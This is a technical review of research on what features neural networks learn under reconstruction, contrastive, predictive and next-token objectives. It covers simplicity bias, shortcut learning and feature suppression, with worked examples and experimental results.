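A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so a feature affects the loss in proportion to how much of the picture it changes. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, start with the linear case, where this is exact. A linear encoder compresses each image to $K$ numbers, and a linear decoder rebuilds the image from them. Principal component analysis achieves the lowest squared error by keeping the $K$ directions along which the data vary most.

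Suppose that images vary in just two directions. Overall brightness has a variance of 90 and says nothing about the label. The second direction has a variance of 10 and carries the label, with cats at $+\sqrt{10}$ and dogs at $-\sqrt{10}$. The encoder may keep one number. If it keeps a direction at an angle $\theta$ from brightness, the error is the variance it fails to capture:

$$\text{error}(\theta)=100-(90\cos^2\theta+10\sin^2\theta)$$

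Keeping brightness ($\theta=0$) leaves an error of 10, and keeping the label direction ($\theta=90^\circ$) leaves 90. The best encoder therefore keeps brightness, and a classifier that uses its output can only guess between cat and dog. Under contrastive learning the two encoders could score equally, but here the one that keeps the label direction has strictly higher error. An encoder that could output two numbers would keep both directions.

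Real photographs show a similar mismatch. Balestriero and LeCun trained a classifier on labeled images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, after removing parts of each image. With only the highest-variance directions, which explained 90% of the variance in pixel values, the classifier reached 45% accuracy. With only the lowest-variance directions, which explained 20%, it reached 55%. The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%, and the second contains many more directions, because variance in natural images falls off steeply from one direction to the next. The experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to what helps recognition, but not that each low-variance direction is informative. The two goals largely agree for pictures without backgrounds, and the mismatch grows with busier backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution.

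A large enough network can keep both kinds of direction, but it learns the high-variance ones first and the useful ones much later. For nonlinear encoders, the linear analysis is exact only when the decoder is linear or at the start of training, so Balestriero and LeCun tested deep networks and found the same order. They also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification task to one network in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy could range from about 50% to almost 90%, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a network has learned the categories.

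In the linear case, masking parts of the image changes which directions the best encoder keeps, and on images with complicated backgrounds it often brings them closer to the ones useful for recognition. The best size for the hidden patches differs between datasets, and on some simple images masking makes the match worse. Adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel provably makes no difference in this setting. The choice of corruption therefore affects which features the encoder keeps, even in a method that never compares two views.

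### When to match representations and when to rebuild the input

Van Assel and colleagues solved linear versions of both families exactly, which allows a direct comparison. They assume that useful and irrelevant features lie in separate directions, and that augmentation adds random variation along those same directions. Their solutions then amount to ranking the directions by a score. If a direction has variance $v$ and the augmentation adds variance $a$ to it, the scores are

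$$\text{joint embedding: }\frac{v}{v+a}\qquad\qquad\text{reconstruction: }\frac{v^2}{v+a}$$

and the encoder keeps the directions with the highest scores. The joint-embedding score depends only on how badly the augmentation disturbs a direction relative to its size. The reconstruction score also grows with the size itself. Applied to the example with brightness (variance 90) and the label (variance 10), with an augmentation that changes only brightness, the formulas give:

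| Variance added to brightness | Joint embedding: brightness / label | Reconstruction: brightness / label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1 | 90 / 10 |
| 90 | 0.5 / 1 | 45 / 10 |
| 810 | 0.1 / 1 | 9 / 10 |

Without augmentation, joint embedding rewards encoding brightness and encoding the label equally, a tie like the one in Robinson's first proposition. With any random change to brightness, it rewards encoding the label more. Reconstruction keeps encoding brightness until the added variance exceeds 720, eight times the natural variance.

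Reconstruction does better than joint embedding when the useful feature has the larger variance and the augmentation is badly chosen. If the useful direction has a variance of 90 and the irrelevant one 10, and the augmentation adds 30 to the useful direction only, joint embedding scores the useful direction at 0.75 and the irrelevant one at 1, so it keeps the wrong one. Reconstruction scores them at 67.5 and 10, so it keeps the useful one. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and suitable augmentations are unknown, and joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong or good augmentations are available. They expect strong irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, in most real data.

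They also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise or pixelation. From the mildest level to the most severe, linear probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for the masked autoencoder and 10.5% for DINO. This fits the theory, although the two methods differ in more than their losses.

More data does not make up for a poor augmentation in either family. In the linear model, a network trained on labels learns to ignore irrelevant variation once it has seen enough examples, because the same label appears with different backgrounds. A self-supervised network has no labels, so unless the augmentation disturbs the irrelevant features enough, it keeps them even with infinitely many images.

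### Augmentations as a human choice

Von Kügelgen and colleagues say an augmentation divides an image's properties into content, which it never changes, and style, which it may change. Under their assumptions, the trained encoder recovers the content and discards the style, so whoever chooses the augmentations decides what counts as content. They note that designers make this choice using "human intelligence and domain knowledge", and that choosing this way is arguably a weak form of supervision.

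The division is less tidy in practice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under coloured lights and against coloured backgrounds. None of their augmentations was meant to change the object's class, so class should have counted as content. But after training with small crops alone, a linear classifier identified the class with an accuracy of only 0.14, which is chance for seven classes, while the background's hue could be recovered almost perfectly. Training with recolouring alone removed the hues but raised class accuracy only to 0.42. Training with both augmentations raised it to 1.00.

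The theorem guarantees that content survives when the output size is right and training reaches the optimum, but in these runs the encoder lost a property that the augmentations were supposed to preserve. A likely reason, given by Robinson's propositions, is that background hue was enough to match the crops while it was available. To get the encoder to learn the class, the designers had to change the competing features as well as preserve the class, and they could do this because they already knew they wanted the class.

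An encoder that keeps content can't discard all information about style when style depends on content. If a bird's species largely determines its colour, an encoder that keeps the species also keeps information about the colour. In simulations where all the properties were independent, the representation explained 6 to 7% of the variation in style. It explained 37% when the content properties were correlated with one another, as were the style properties, and 80% when content also influenced style.

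### Predicting the next moment

Video offers a second view without artificial distortions, because the next moment serves as the target. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the next observation from the current one. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, proved which features an ideally trained JEPA keeps when its representation is too small for all of them. It keeps the set $S$ that maximises

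$$I(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S))$$

among the sets that exactly fill the available space. Here $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features at time $t$, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the current values give about the next ones.

A feature that never changes during a clip scores well on this measure because its current value determines its next value. Levy and colleagues use this to explain earlier experiments. In one, most of the representation encoded a small pattern that stayed fixed throughout each sequence. In another, a network given video of the game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but not the fast-moving ball. A watermark or a scratch on the lens would have the same advantage over the content people watch a video to see.

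But the formula scores features as a set, so an unpredictable feature can stay if it helps predict the others. A traffic light may change at random, yet its colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. In controlled image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that networks represented an unpredictable feature better as it became more useful for predicting the rest. A representation can therefore keep human concepts that are hard to predict but help predict many other features, provided it also includes those features.

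### Next-token prediction

Language models avoid the ties of contrastive learning, at least in principle. Let $X$ be the next token and $r$ everything that the model's representation retains of the text so far. With the best possible output, the average log loss is $H(X\mid r)$, the uncertainty about the token that remains once $r$ is known. If the representation also includes a feature $z$ of the text, the loss falls by

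$$H(X\mid r)-H(X\mid r,z)=I(X;z\mid r)\ge 0$$

The reduction is zero only if $z$ adds no information about the next token beyond what $r$ already contains. A perfect predictor therefore cannot lack any information that would improve its predictions. A model can satisfy a contrastive loss using colour alone, but in next-token prediction, knowing a sentence's tense still helps when the model already knows its topic.

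The argument shows that the model retains information, but not that it encodes human concepts. Suppose that every honest answer in the training text were confident and every dishonest answer hesitant. Tracking confidence would then give the same loss as tracking honesty, and tracking both would not lower it. Real correlations are looser, and each exception creates some training pressure to separate the two. The formula also does not determine how prominent a feature will be or whether a linear probe can find it.

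Real models predict imperfectly, and learning a rare feature reduces their average loss only slightly. Suppose recognising sarcasm doubles the probability of the correct token from 0.25 to 0.5, but only for one token in 10,000. The loss falls by one bit on that token, or 0.0001 bits per token on average. A spelling pattern that reduces the loss by 0.01 bits on every token has a hundred times the effect, so a model with limited capacity does better to learn that pattern first.

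The order of learning follows a similar pattern. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens early in training and rare ones much later. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that models learn broad distinctions of meaning, such as plants versus other things, before finer ones. In its theory, learning time is inversely proportional to how strongly a distinction shows up in the statistics of the text, so a distinction half as strong takes twice as long to learn. The proof uses squared-error loss instead of log loss, and the evidence for log loss is experimental. This order tends to favor common human categories, many of which are broad and frequent, over subtle distinctions that seldom help predict the next word.

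Sometimes the training procedure gives rare cases less weight than the loss does. At a minimum of the log loss, a model's average probability for each token matches the token's frequency in the data. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) tested whether training reaches this match, using a small model and artificial text with 2,048 tokens. With one common setting of Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights, the model gave the rarest tokens on average only about 7% of the probability they should have had. A modified version of Adam raised this to about 87%, and a different setting of standard Adam nearly removed the bias.

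A feature may also matter only for later words. When a transformer, the usual design for language models, processes a token, it can use its representations of earlier tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes how training can therefore produce features that do not help predict the next token. The network may compute a feature because a later prediction will use it, or because a mechanism that is useful at one position also runs at others.

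This does not always happen, even when the loss would reward it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution of texts, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, but they dispute that training will find such a predictor. In their test, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. During training it sees the correct path up to the current step, so after the first step it can find each next point by looking up the only connection that leads onward, without considering the goal. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal.

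The easy lookup fits nearly all the tokens, so the model has only one token from which to learn about the goal. With five paths, guessing that step adds about 2.3 bits to the log loss every time, so the loss does reflect the missing feature. Bachmann and Nagarajan nevertheless found that a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, both failed on new examples of the same kind. In some settings, the failure disappeared when the models had to predict several tokens ahead without seeing the earlier part of the answer. So the networks could learn the feature, but ordinary next-token training had given them an easier way to predict almost everything else.

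## Laboratory experiments on simplicity bias and easy-feature dominance

Bachmann and Nagarajan could tell which feature their networks had missed because they had designed the task. Researchers who study simplicity bias also build their own data, so they know every feature in it, how well each one predicts the target and how hard each one is to compute. Most of these experiments train networks on labels, so they are only indirect evidence about self-supervised training. They address two separate questions: which feature a network uses when an easy one and a hard one both predict the same label, and how much of the representation each feature takes up when the network learns both perfectly.

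### Which of two predictive features a network uses

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each training image by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Telling cars from trucks is harder than telling zeros from ones, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

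To see which half of the image a network used, the researchers shuffled one half among the test images so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs changed neither their answers nor their confidence. A network trained this way therefore gives the same answer, with the same confidence, for a zero paired with a truck as for a zero paired with a car. The result was the same for four standard image network designs.

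Shah and colleagues used artificial data, in which each feature is a single number, to measure simplicity exactly. They defined a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all negative values belong to one class and all positive values to the other, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate across five bands of values. Networks of several designs relied only on the simplest feature, even when the data also contained 249 complex ones. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

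The networks preferred the simple feature even when relying on it made them less accurate. In another test, the simple feature could predict the right label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always could. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training examples, which suggests that they memorised most of the cases the simple feature could not settle. Neither combining several networks nor training on inputs altered to cause mistakes made them use the complex features.

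These tests show which features a network uses, but not which ones it encodes. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the stacked pictures again, ranked the components of trained networks by importance, and found that the top-ranked ones generally do respond to the photographs. The data are also unusually tidy. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers chose such partly artificial images because they had no general definition of a feature.

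Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined networks' representations as well as their outputs. Their images showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Linear probes could read all three properties from the upper layers of an untrained network, colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on labels that two of the properties predicted equally well. With colour and shape as the two properties, the trained network encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers worse than before training. With shape and texture, it encoded shape better. The untrained networks had the same order, so part of the preference comes from the network's design rather than the data. The preference also differs from that of people, who mostly classify solid objects by shape.

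Hermann and Lampinen also made an easy feature compete with a more reliable one, using strings of 32 ones and zeros as inputs. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature but not the hard one, which depended on whether two inputs differed (an exclusive-or). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes did little better. In this case, networks that didn't use the hard feature had largely suppressed it in their representations, rather than keeping it unused.

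### Predictive and available features

Reliability and ease are separate properties, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied them independently. They call the first predictivity, meaning how often the feature indicates the right label, and the second availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Each of their examples starts from two numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$, and the network receives

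$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more informative.

When two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier makes some use of the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much further a network goes:

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{network}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

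Reliance on the shortcut is measured as how closely a network's decisions follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the core feature. When both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For example, they favoured a shortcut that was 85% predictive over a core feature that was 90% predictive when the shortcut was 64 times the size. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. An approximate analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks.

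In images, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues tested images of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour carrying one of the two features. When the circle was much larger, a standard image network relied on the circle's colour even though the square's colour predicted the label better. Size therefore matters when the loss depends only on the labels, as well as in reconstruction methods.

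This may help explain why classifiers use green fields to recognise cows, since the background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does. On photographs of land and water birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Removing patches of the background, taking out its colour and enlarging the bird each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings. Outside artificial data, though, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the correct label increases.

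### When a network learns both features

In these experiments the features compete to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. In their simplest test, a network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports two things about it:

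$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, so knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it. The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new examples.

To measure prominence, they predicted the representation from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. If $\phi(I)$ is the representation of input $I$, measured from its average, and $W_f$ is the best linear predictor of it from the feature's value $f(I)$, the share of variance that the feature explains is

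$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f(I)-\phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

In a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature typically explains more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output and the hard one about 5%, although the network outputs both equally well. The easy feature's share keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while the network is learning the hard one.

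One cause is the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "X or Y, but not both" as "at least one, and not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the representation, and the simple measure doesn't credit these to the hard feature. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Some of the easy feature's apparent dominance therefore comes from how the features are measured.

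Simplicity alone is not enough to predict which feature will dominate in an unfamiliar network. A feature present in 10% of examples took up less of the representation than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to take up more, as did those with more possible values. Easy features did not always dominate. In residual networks, a common design for images, shape accounted for more variance than colour even though the networks learned colour first, but this reversed when the images contained three objects. Some networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

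A feature that accounts for little of the variance in a network's representation can still be essential to its behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the representations of inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test example without changing its answer about the other feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, so that answer might be easier to disrupt.

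Many methods for studying networks treat high variance as a sign of importance. In one network, keeping only the two directions of greatest variance preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard feature at chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break a network's activity into simpler parts, may have the same weakness. They are trained to reconstruct that activity with the smallest squared error, and capturing the high-variance parts reduces that error most. Lampinen and colleagues argued this but did not test it.

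Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis measures how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs, then compares that pattern with another network's. By this measure, two networks that computed the same pair of hard features were each less similar to the other than to a network that computed only easy features. Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled one trained on the easy feature alone. The 2025 follow-up therefore raises the possibility that reported convergence between models mostly reflects the easiest features, though it notes that shared constraints on learning could also explain the convergence.

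Changing a model's representation and observing how its behaviour changes is a stronger test, but researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose what to change. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect.

A feature's prominence in the representation also affects later training. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Feedback that fits both honesty and a confident tone is therefore likely to reinforce whichever takes up more of the representation, which matters for Wentworth's hope that later training will pick up a concept the network already has.

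### When more data pays for a longer rule

These experiments might suggest that a network never gives up a shortcut once it has found one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that this depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as finding the shortest way to send someone a list of labels, when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender transmits a rule for predicting the labels, then whatever extra information the recipient needs to correct its errors. For $N$ examples the expected total is

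$$\text{cost}(N)=L+N\,h$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule in bits and $h$ is the average number of bits needed per label once the recipient has the rule. If the rule is wrong at random in a fraction $e$ of cases, then

$$h=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong 10% of the time, while a more complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is wrong 1% of the time. Correcting the errors takes an average of 0.469 bits per example for the shortcut and 0.081 for the complex rule. The complex rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits per example, so it requires fewer bits in total after about 2,300 examples.

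| Examples | Total for the 100-bit rule | Total for the 1,000-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 1,081 bits |
| 2,318 | 1,187 bits | 1,187 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 1,808 bits |

This arithmetic helps explain the earlier experiments. In the stacked pictures the digit always gave the right label, so a longer rule that used the photograph would not have saved any bits on the labels, however much data there was. In Hermann and Lampinen's test, moving from a feature with 80% predictivity to one with 90% saves 0.253 bits per example. They trained on 256 examples, so the switch would shorten the total description only if the hard rule was less than about 65 bits longer.

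The case in which Shah and colleagues' networks lost accuracy is less clear. The simple feature gave no information about one example in ten, so adding a perfect rule based on the complex features would have saved an average of 0.1 bits per example. Without the simple feature, the same rule would have saved one bit per example. A training set large enough to teach the complex features on their own could therefore be ten times too small for an ideal compressor to add them to the simple one. The networks may also not have behaved like ideal compressors.

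To test the account, Marty and colleagues measured the length of a network's rule by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up the extra prediction errors made before the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. They then trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least five. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually rather than suddenly as the theory predicts, partly because the theory considers only rules that use separate features.

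In a second version, more data made the networks less robust. The researchers reversed 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Colour could predict every label, but its meaning was reversed in half the images, and only a small watermark showed which ones. To use colour, a network had to memorise 100 random watermark patterns. With a moderate amount of data, the networks' preference for simple rules kept them relying on shape. When given more data, they switched to using the watermarks, which would fail as soon as the patterns changed.

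Self-supervised models train on enormous datasets, so on this account they should stop relying on shortcuts that leave avoidable errors. But they should then use whichever features predict best, whether those are human concepts or complicated artefacts of data collection. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to use later, because the network has already learned part of their structure. This would support Wentworth's argument, but they did not test it, since all their networks started from random weights.

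### When a preference for simplicity helps

Without some preference for simple rules, a network could memorise its training examples and fail on everything else. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) tests how much of this preference is useful in CLIP, an image model trained on captioned images. The paper measures the preference by comparing the model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. It then adjusts the preference by smoothing each unit's response in CLIP's residual networks and rescaling each layer's activity in its transformer.

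A stronger preference for gradual changes often helped, but the best strength depended on the task and the network. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, one residual network's accuracy on a newer set of similar pictures rose from 90.2% to 92.3%. However, the same setting lowered its accuracy against one standard attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake, from 41.2% to 26.6%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, which contain more fine detail, the residual networks did best with a smaller adjustment. The transformer already had a stronger preference for gradual changes, and it did best on these photographs when the researchers weakened that preference.

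These results are hard to combine with the others because the researchers measure simplicity differently. A few random watermarks are simple by Marty and colleagues' measure, since a network can memorise them quickly, but complex by Chang and colleagues' measure, since they vary sharply from one pixel to the next. A model biased towards gradual changes may therefore avoid shortcuts like these watermarks and still learn others, such as background colour.

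### What carries over to training without labels

Networks also learn simple patterns first when they train without labels. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) examined networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. For about the first thousand training steps, a network did equally well on real pictures and on artificial ones that matched them only in their averages and the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it had not yet learned anything else about real pictures. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, describes similar findings for language models, whose early predictions follow the frequencies of single words and then of word pairs. It also cautions that networks may learn the most common patterns first, and that the common patterns in our data may happen to be simple.

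The complete neglect of a hard feature is less likely to carry over to self-supervised pretraining. In the stacked pictures, the digit alone was enough to predict the label, but a network trained to reconstruct those pictures would also have to reproduce the vehicle, which it could not do from the digit. Next-token prediction also has many different targets, so a feature that doesn't help predict one word may help predict another. Contrastive learning is closer to the labelled experiments, because a single shared feature can be enough to match two views.

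Lampinen and colleagues found easy-feature dominance in networks that had to learn every feature, which makes it a more likely result of training with many targets. But their evidence comes from small networks, artificial data and labelled outputs. A concurrent study they cite found broadly compatible patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, but that network also learned from labels. They note that language models can reorganise their representations to suit the context, which their own tests did not capture.

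## Experiments that plant competing features in contrastive learning

If one shared feature is enough to match two views of an image, a contrastive network may never learn another. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a second feature to pictures and controlling how much it helped with matching. They trained networks with SimCLR, then used linear probes to check whether the networks still learned what the original pictures showed.

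### Digits on photographs

For their first dataset, they overlaid copies of a handwritten digit at nine fixed positions on each ImageNet photograph. They varied the number of distinct digit images. With only a few, many photographs shared a digit image, but with thousands, the digit image nearly identified the photograph. As the number rose, probes classified the digits more accurately and the photographed objects much less accurately. Changing the batch size or the depth of the network's last layers made almost no difference.

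A network trained on the ImageNet labels recognised the objects about equally well however many digits there were, so the digits did not hide the objects. But the digits were unrelated to the labels, so using them would not have helped the network predict the labels, and this result doesn't show that training on labels prevents shortcuts.

The second dataset had two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. The probes then classified digits shown alone. Their accuracy on the small digit, in per cent, was:

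| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit. It still recognised the large one with about 99% accuracy. SimCLR also reached about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so crowding does not explain the poor result on the small digit.

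In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) used pictures with a digit on a background photograph of an object, and found that the object suppressed the digit instead. SimCLR's features identified the object 47.3% of the time, not far below the 54.5% of a network trained on both kinds of label. They identified the digit only 14.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the network trained on labels. The layout probably matters, since Chen and colleagues had repeated each digit nine times. Digit and object class are both human concepts, so in these experiments one human concept suppresses another, and which one is suppressed depends on how easy each is to use for matching.

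### Why a few random bits are enough

In the third dataset, the added feature had no meaning. A colour picture has red, green and blue channels. Chen and colleagues added more channels containing a random binary code, with the same value at every pixel. The augmentations changed the picture but not the code, so both views of an image had identical codes. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning about handwritten digits, and the same happened with small colour photographs and with ImageNet. On the small photographs, fewer than 15 bits made the networks ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a stored queue of extra negatives did not prevent this.

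A calculation shows why so few bits suffice. Suppose a batch contains 1,024 images and the network must pick out a view's true partner from 1,024 candidates. Without any information, that takes $\log_2 1024=10$ bits. A random code of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so the expected number of other images with the same code is

$$\frac{1023}{2^k}$$

With 5 bits, about 32 other images have the same code and about half the task remains. With 10 bits, each image shares its code with one other on average. Some images have a unique code and a few share theirs with two or three others, which leaves an average of 0.83 bits of the task. With 15 bits, about 97% of the images have a unique code and only 0.03 bits remain, so learning to recognise the object can improve the matching only slightly.

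Larger batches offer little protection because doubling the batch adds only one bit to the task, while each extra bit of code halves the number of other images that could be mistaken for the correct match. Chen and colleagues estimate that a 30-bit feature would need a batch of more than a billion images. They also trained networks on images made only of random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads representations apart. That part stopped improving after a few bits.

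The same arithmetic applies to the digits on photographs. Ten digit classes provide at most 3.3 bits, but a thousand distinct images of handwritten digits provide about 10 bits if the network can tell one person's seven from another's.

The random bits hardly affected a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short description and rebuilds the image from it. The bits contain no information about the picture, so encoding them does not reduce the error in the picture's pixels. This result fits the mathematics of the contrastive and reconstruction objectives, and it suggested adding a reconstruction loss to contrastive training as a remedy.

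Feature suppression can also occur in methods that don't use negatives. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that the random bits suppressed other features in BYOL, a joint-embedding method that only matches views. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with their digits and backgrounds: BYOL's features identified the digit 15.5% of the time.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave each captioned photograph its own number, which they drew across the top of the picture in handwritten digits and appended to the captions. They then measured how well models matched pictures with captions, on a scale from 0 to 600. A small model trained from scratch on one collection scored 409 without the numbers, but only 3 when trained with them and tested without them. CLIP, which already had useful features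 from pretraining, scored 448 after fine-tuning on another collection without numbers and 149 after fine-tuning with them, which was below its score before any fine-tuning. Putting the numbers in only the pictures or only the captions did little harm, so the damage occurred because the numbers were useful for matching.

### Trading one feature for another

Robinson and colleagues showed mathematically that a contrastive loss can have equally good solutions with and without a feature, and they also looked for this in trained networks. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, in which colour, shape and texture vary independently. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with copies of a digit, those with a lower loss tended to recognise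 the digit better and the objects worse. These correlations across training settings do not establish that reducing the loss made the other features worse, but they show that a developer who chooses the encoder with the lowest loss may choose the one with the worst object features.

The temperature changed which features the encoders learned. At a high temperature, they represented colour well and the other two features badly. At a low temperature, shape and texture improved and colour got worse. The same changes appeared when Robinson and colleagues made the negatives harder directly. In the two-digit experiment, the small digit also survived longer at the lower temperature. A developer who knows which feature they want can therefore adjust the temperature to favour it.

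### How far the remedies work

Robinson and colleagues wanted to avoid this trade. Their method, implicit feature modification, makes the matching harder by weakening whatever the network currently relies on. It works on the representations, because altering a picture's colour or shape directly is difficult. It moves the partner's representation away from the original view's, and each negative's representation towards it. In the InfoNCE formula, this amounts to subtracting a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the partner's similarity and adding it to every negative's:

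$$p_\varepsilon=\frac{e^{(s(u,v_0)-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s(u,v_0)-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{(s(u,v_i)+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of the ordinary loss and this harder one. In the earlier example, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the partner already has a probability of 98%, so the loss can fall only slightly further. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the similarities become 0.8 and 0.6, the probability falls to 88%, and the loss is seven times as large. The network can then reduce the loss more by finding another difference between the images.

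On the pictures with three features, this improved the encoding of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on ordinary photographs were small. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. For lung scans, the features explained 62% of the variance in one measure of breathing capacity, up from 57%, but some of the other improvements were not statistically significant.

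The method also failed to overcome stronger shortcuts. With Bleeker and colleagues' numbered photographs, it raised fine-tuned CLIP's score on one collection from 437 to 495, still below CLIP's 544 without the numbers. The small model trained from scratch stayed at 3. Modifying the representations may help only when the network already has another feature it can use.

Adding a predictive loss worked better in that case. Li and colleagues first trained a network to fill in hidden patches of an image, then trained it on that task and contrastive matching together. On their pictures of digits and backgrounds, accuracy on the digit rose from about 15% to 88.3%, while accuracy on the background fell only slightly, to 46.5%. A network that ignores the digit cannot fill in its missing parts, so suppressing the digit raises the loss.

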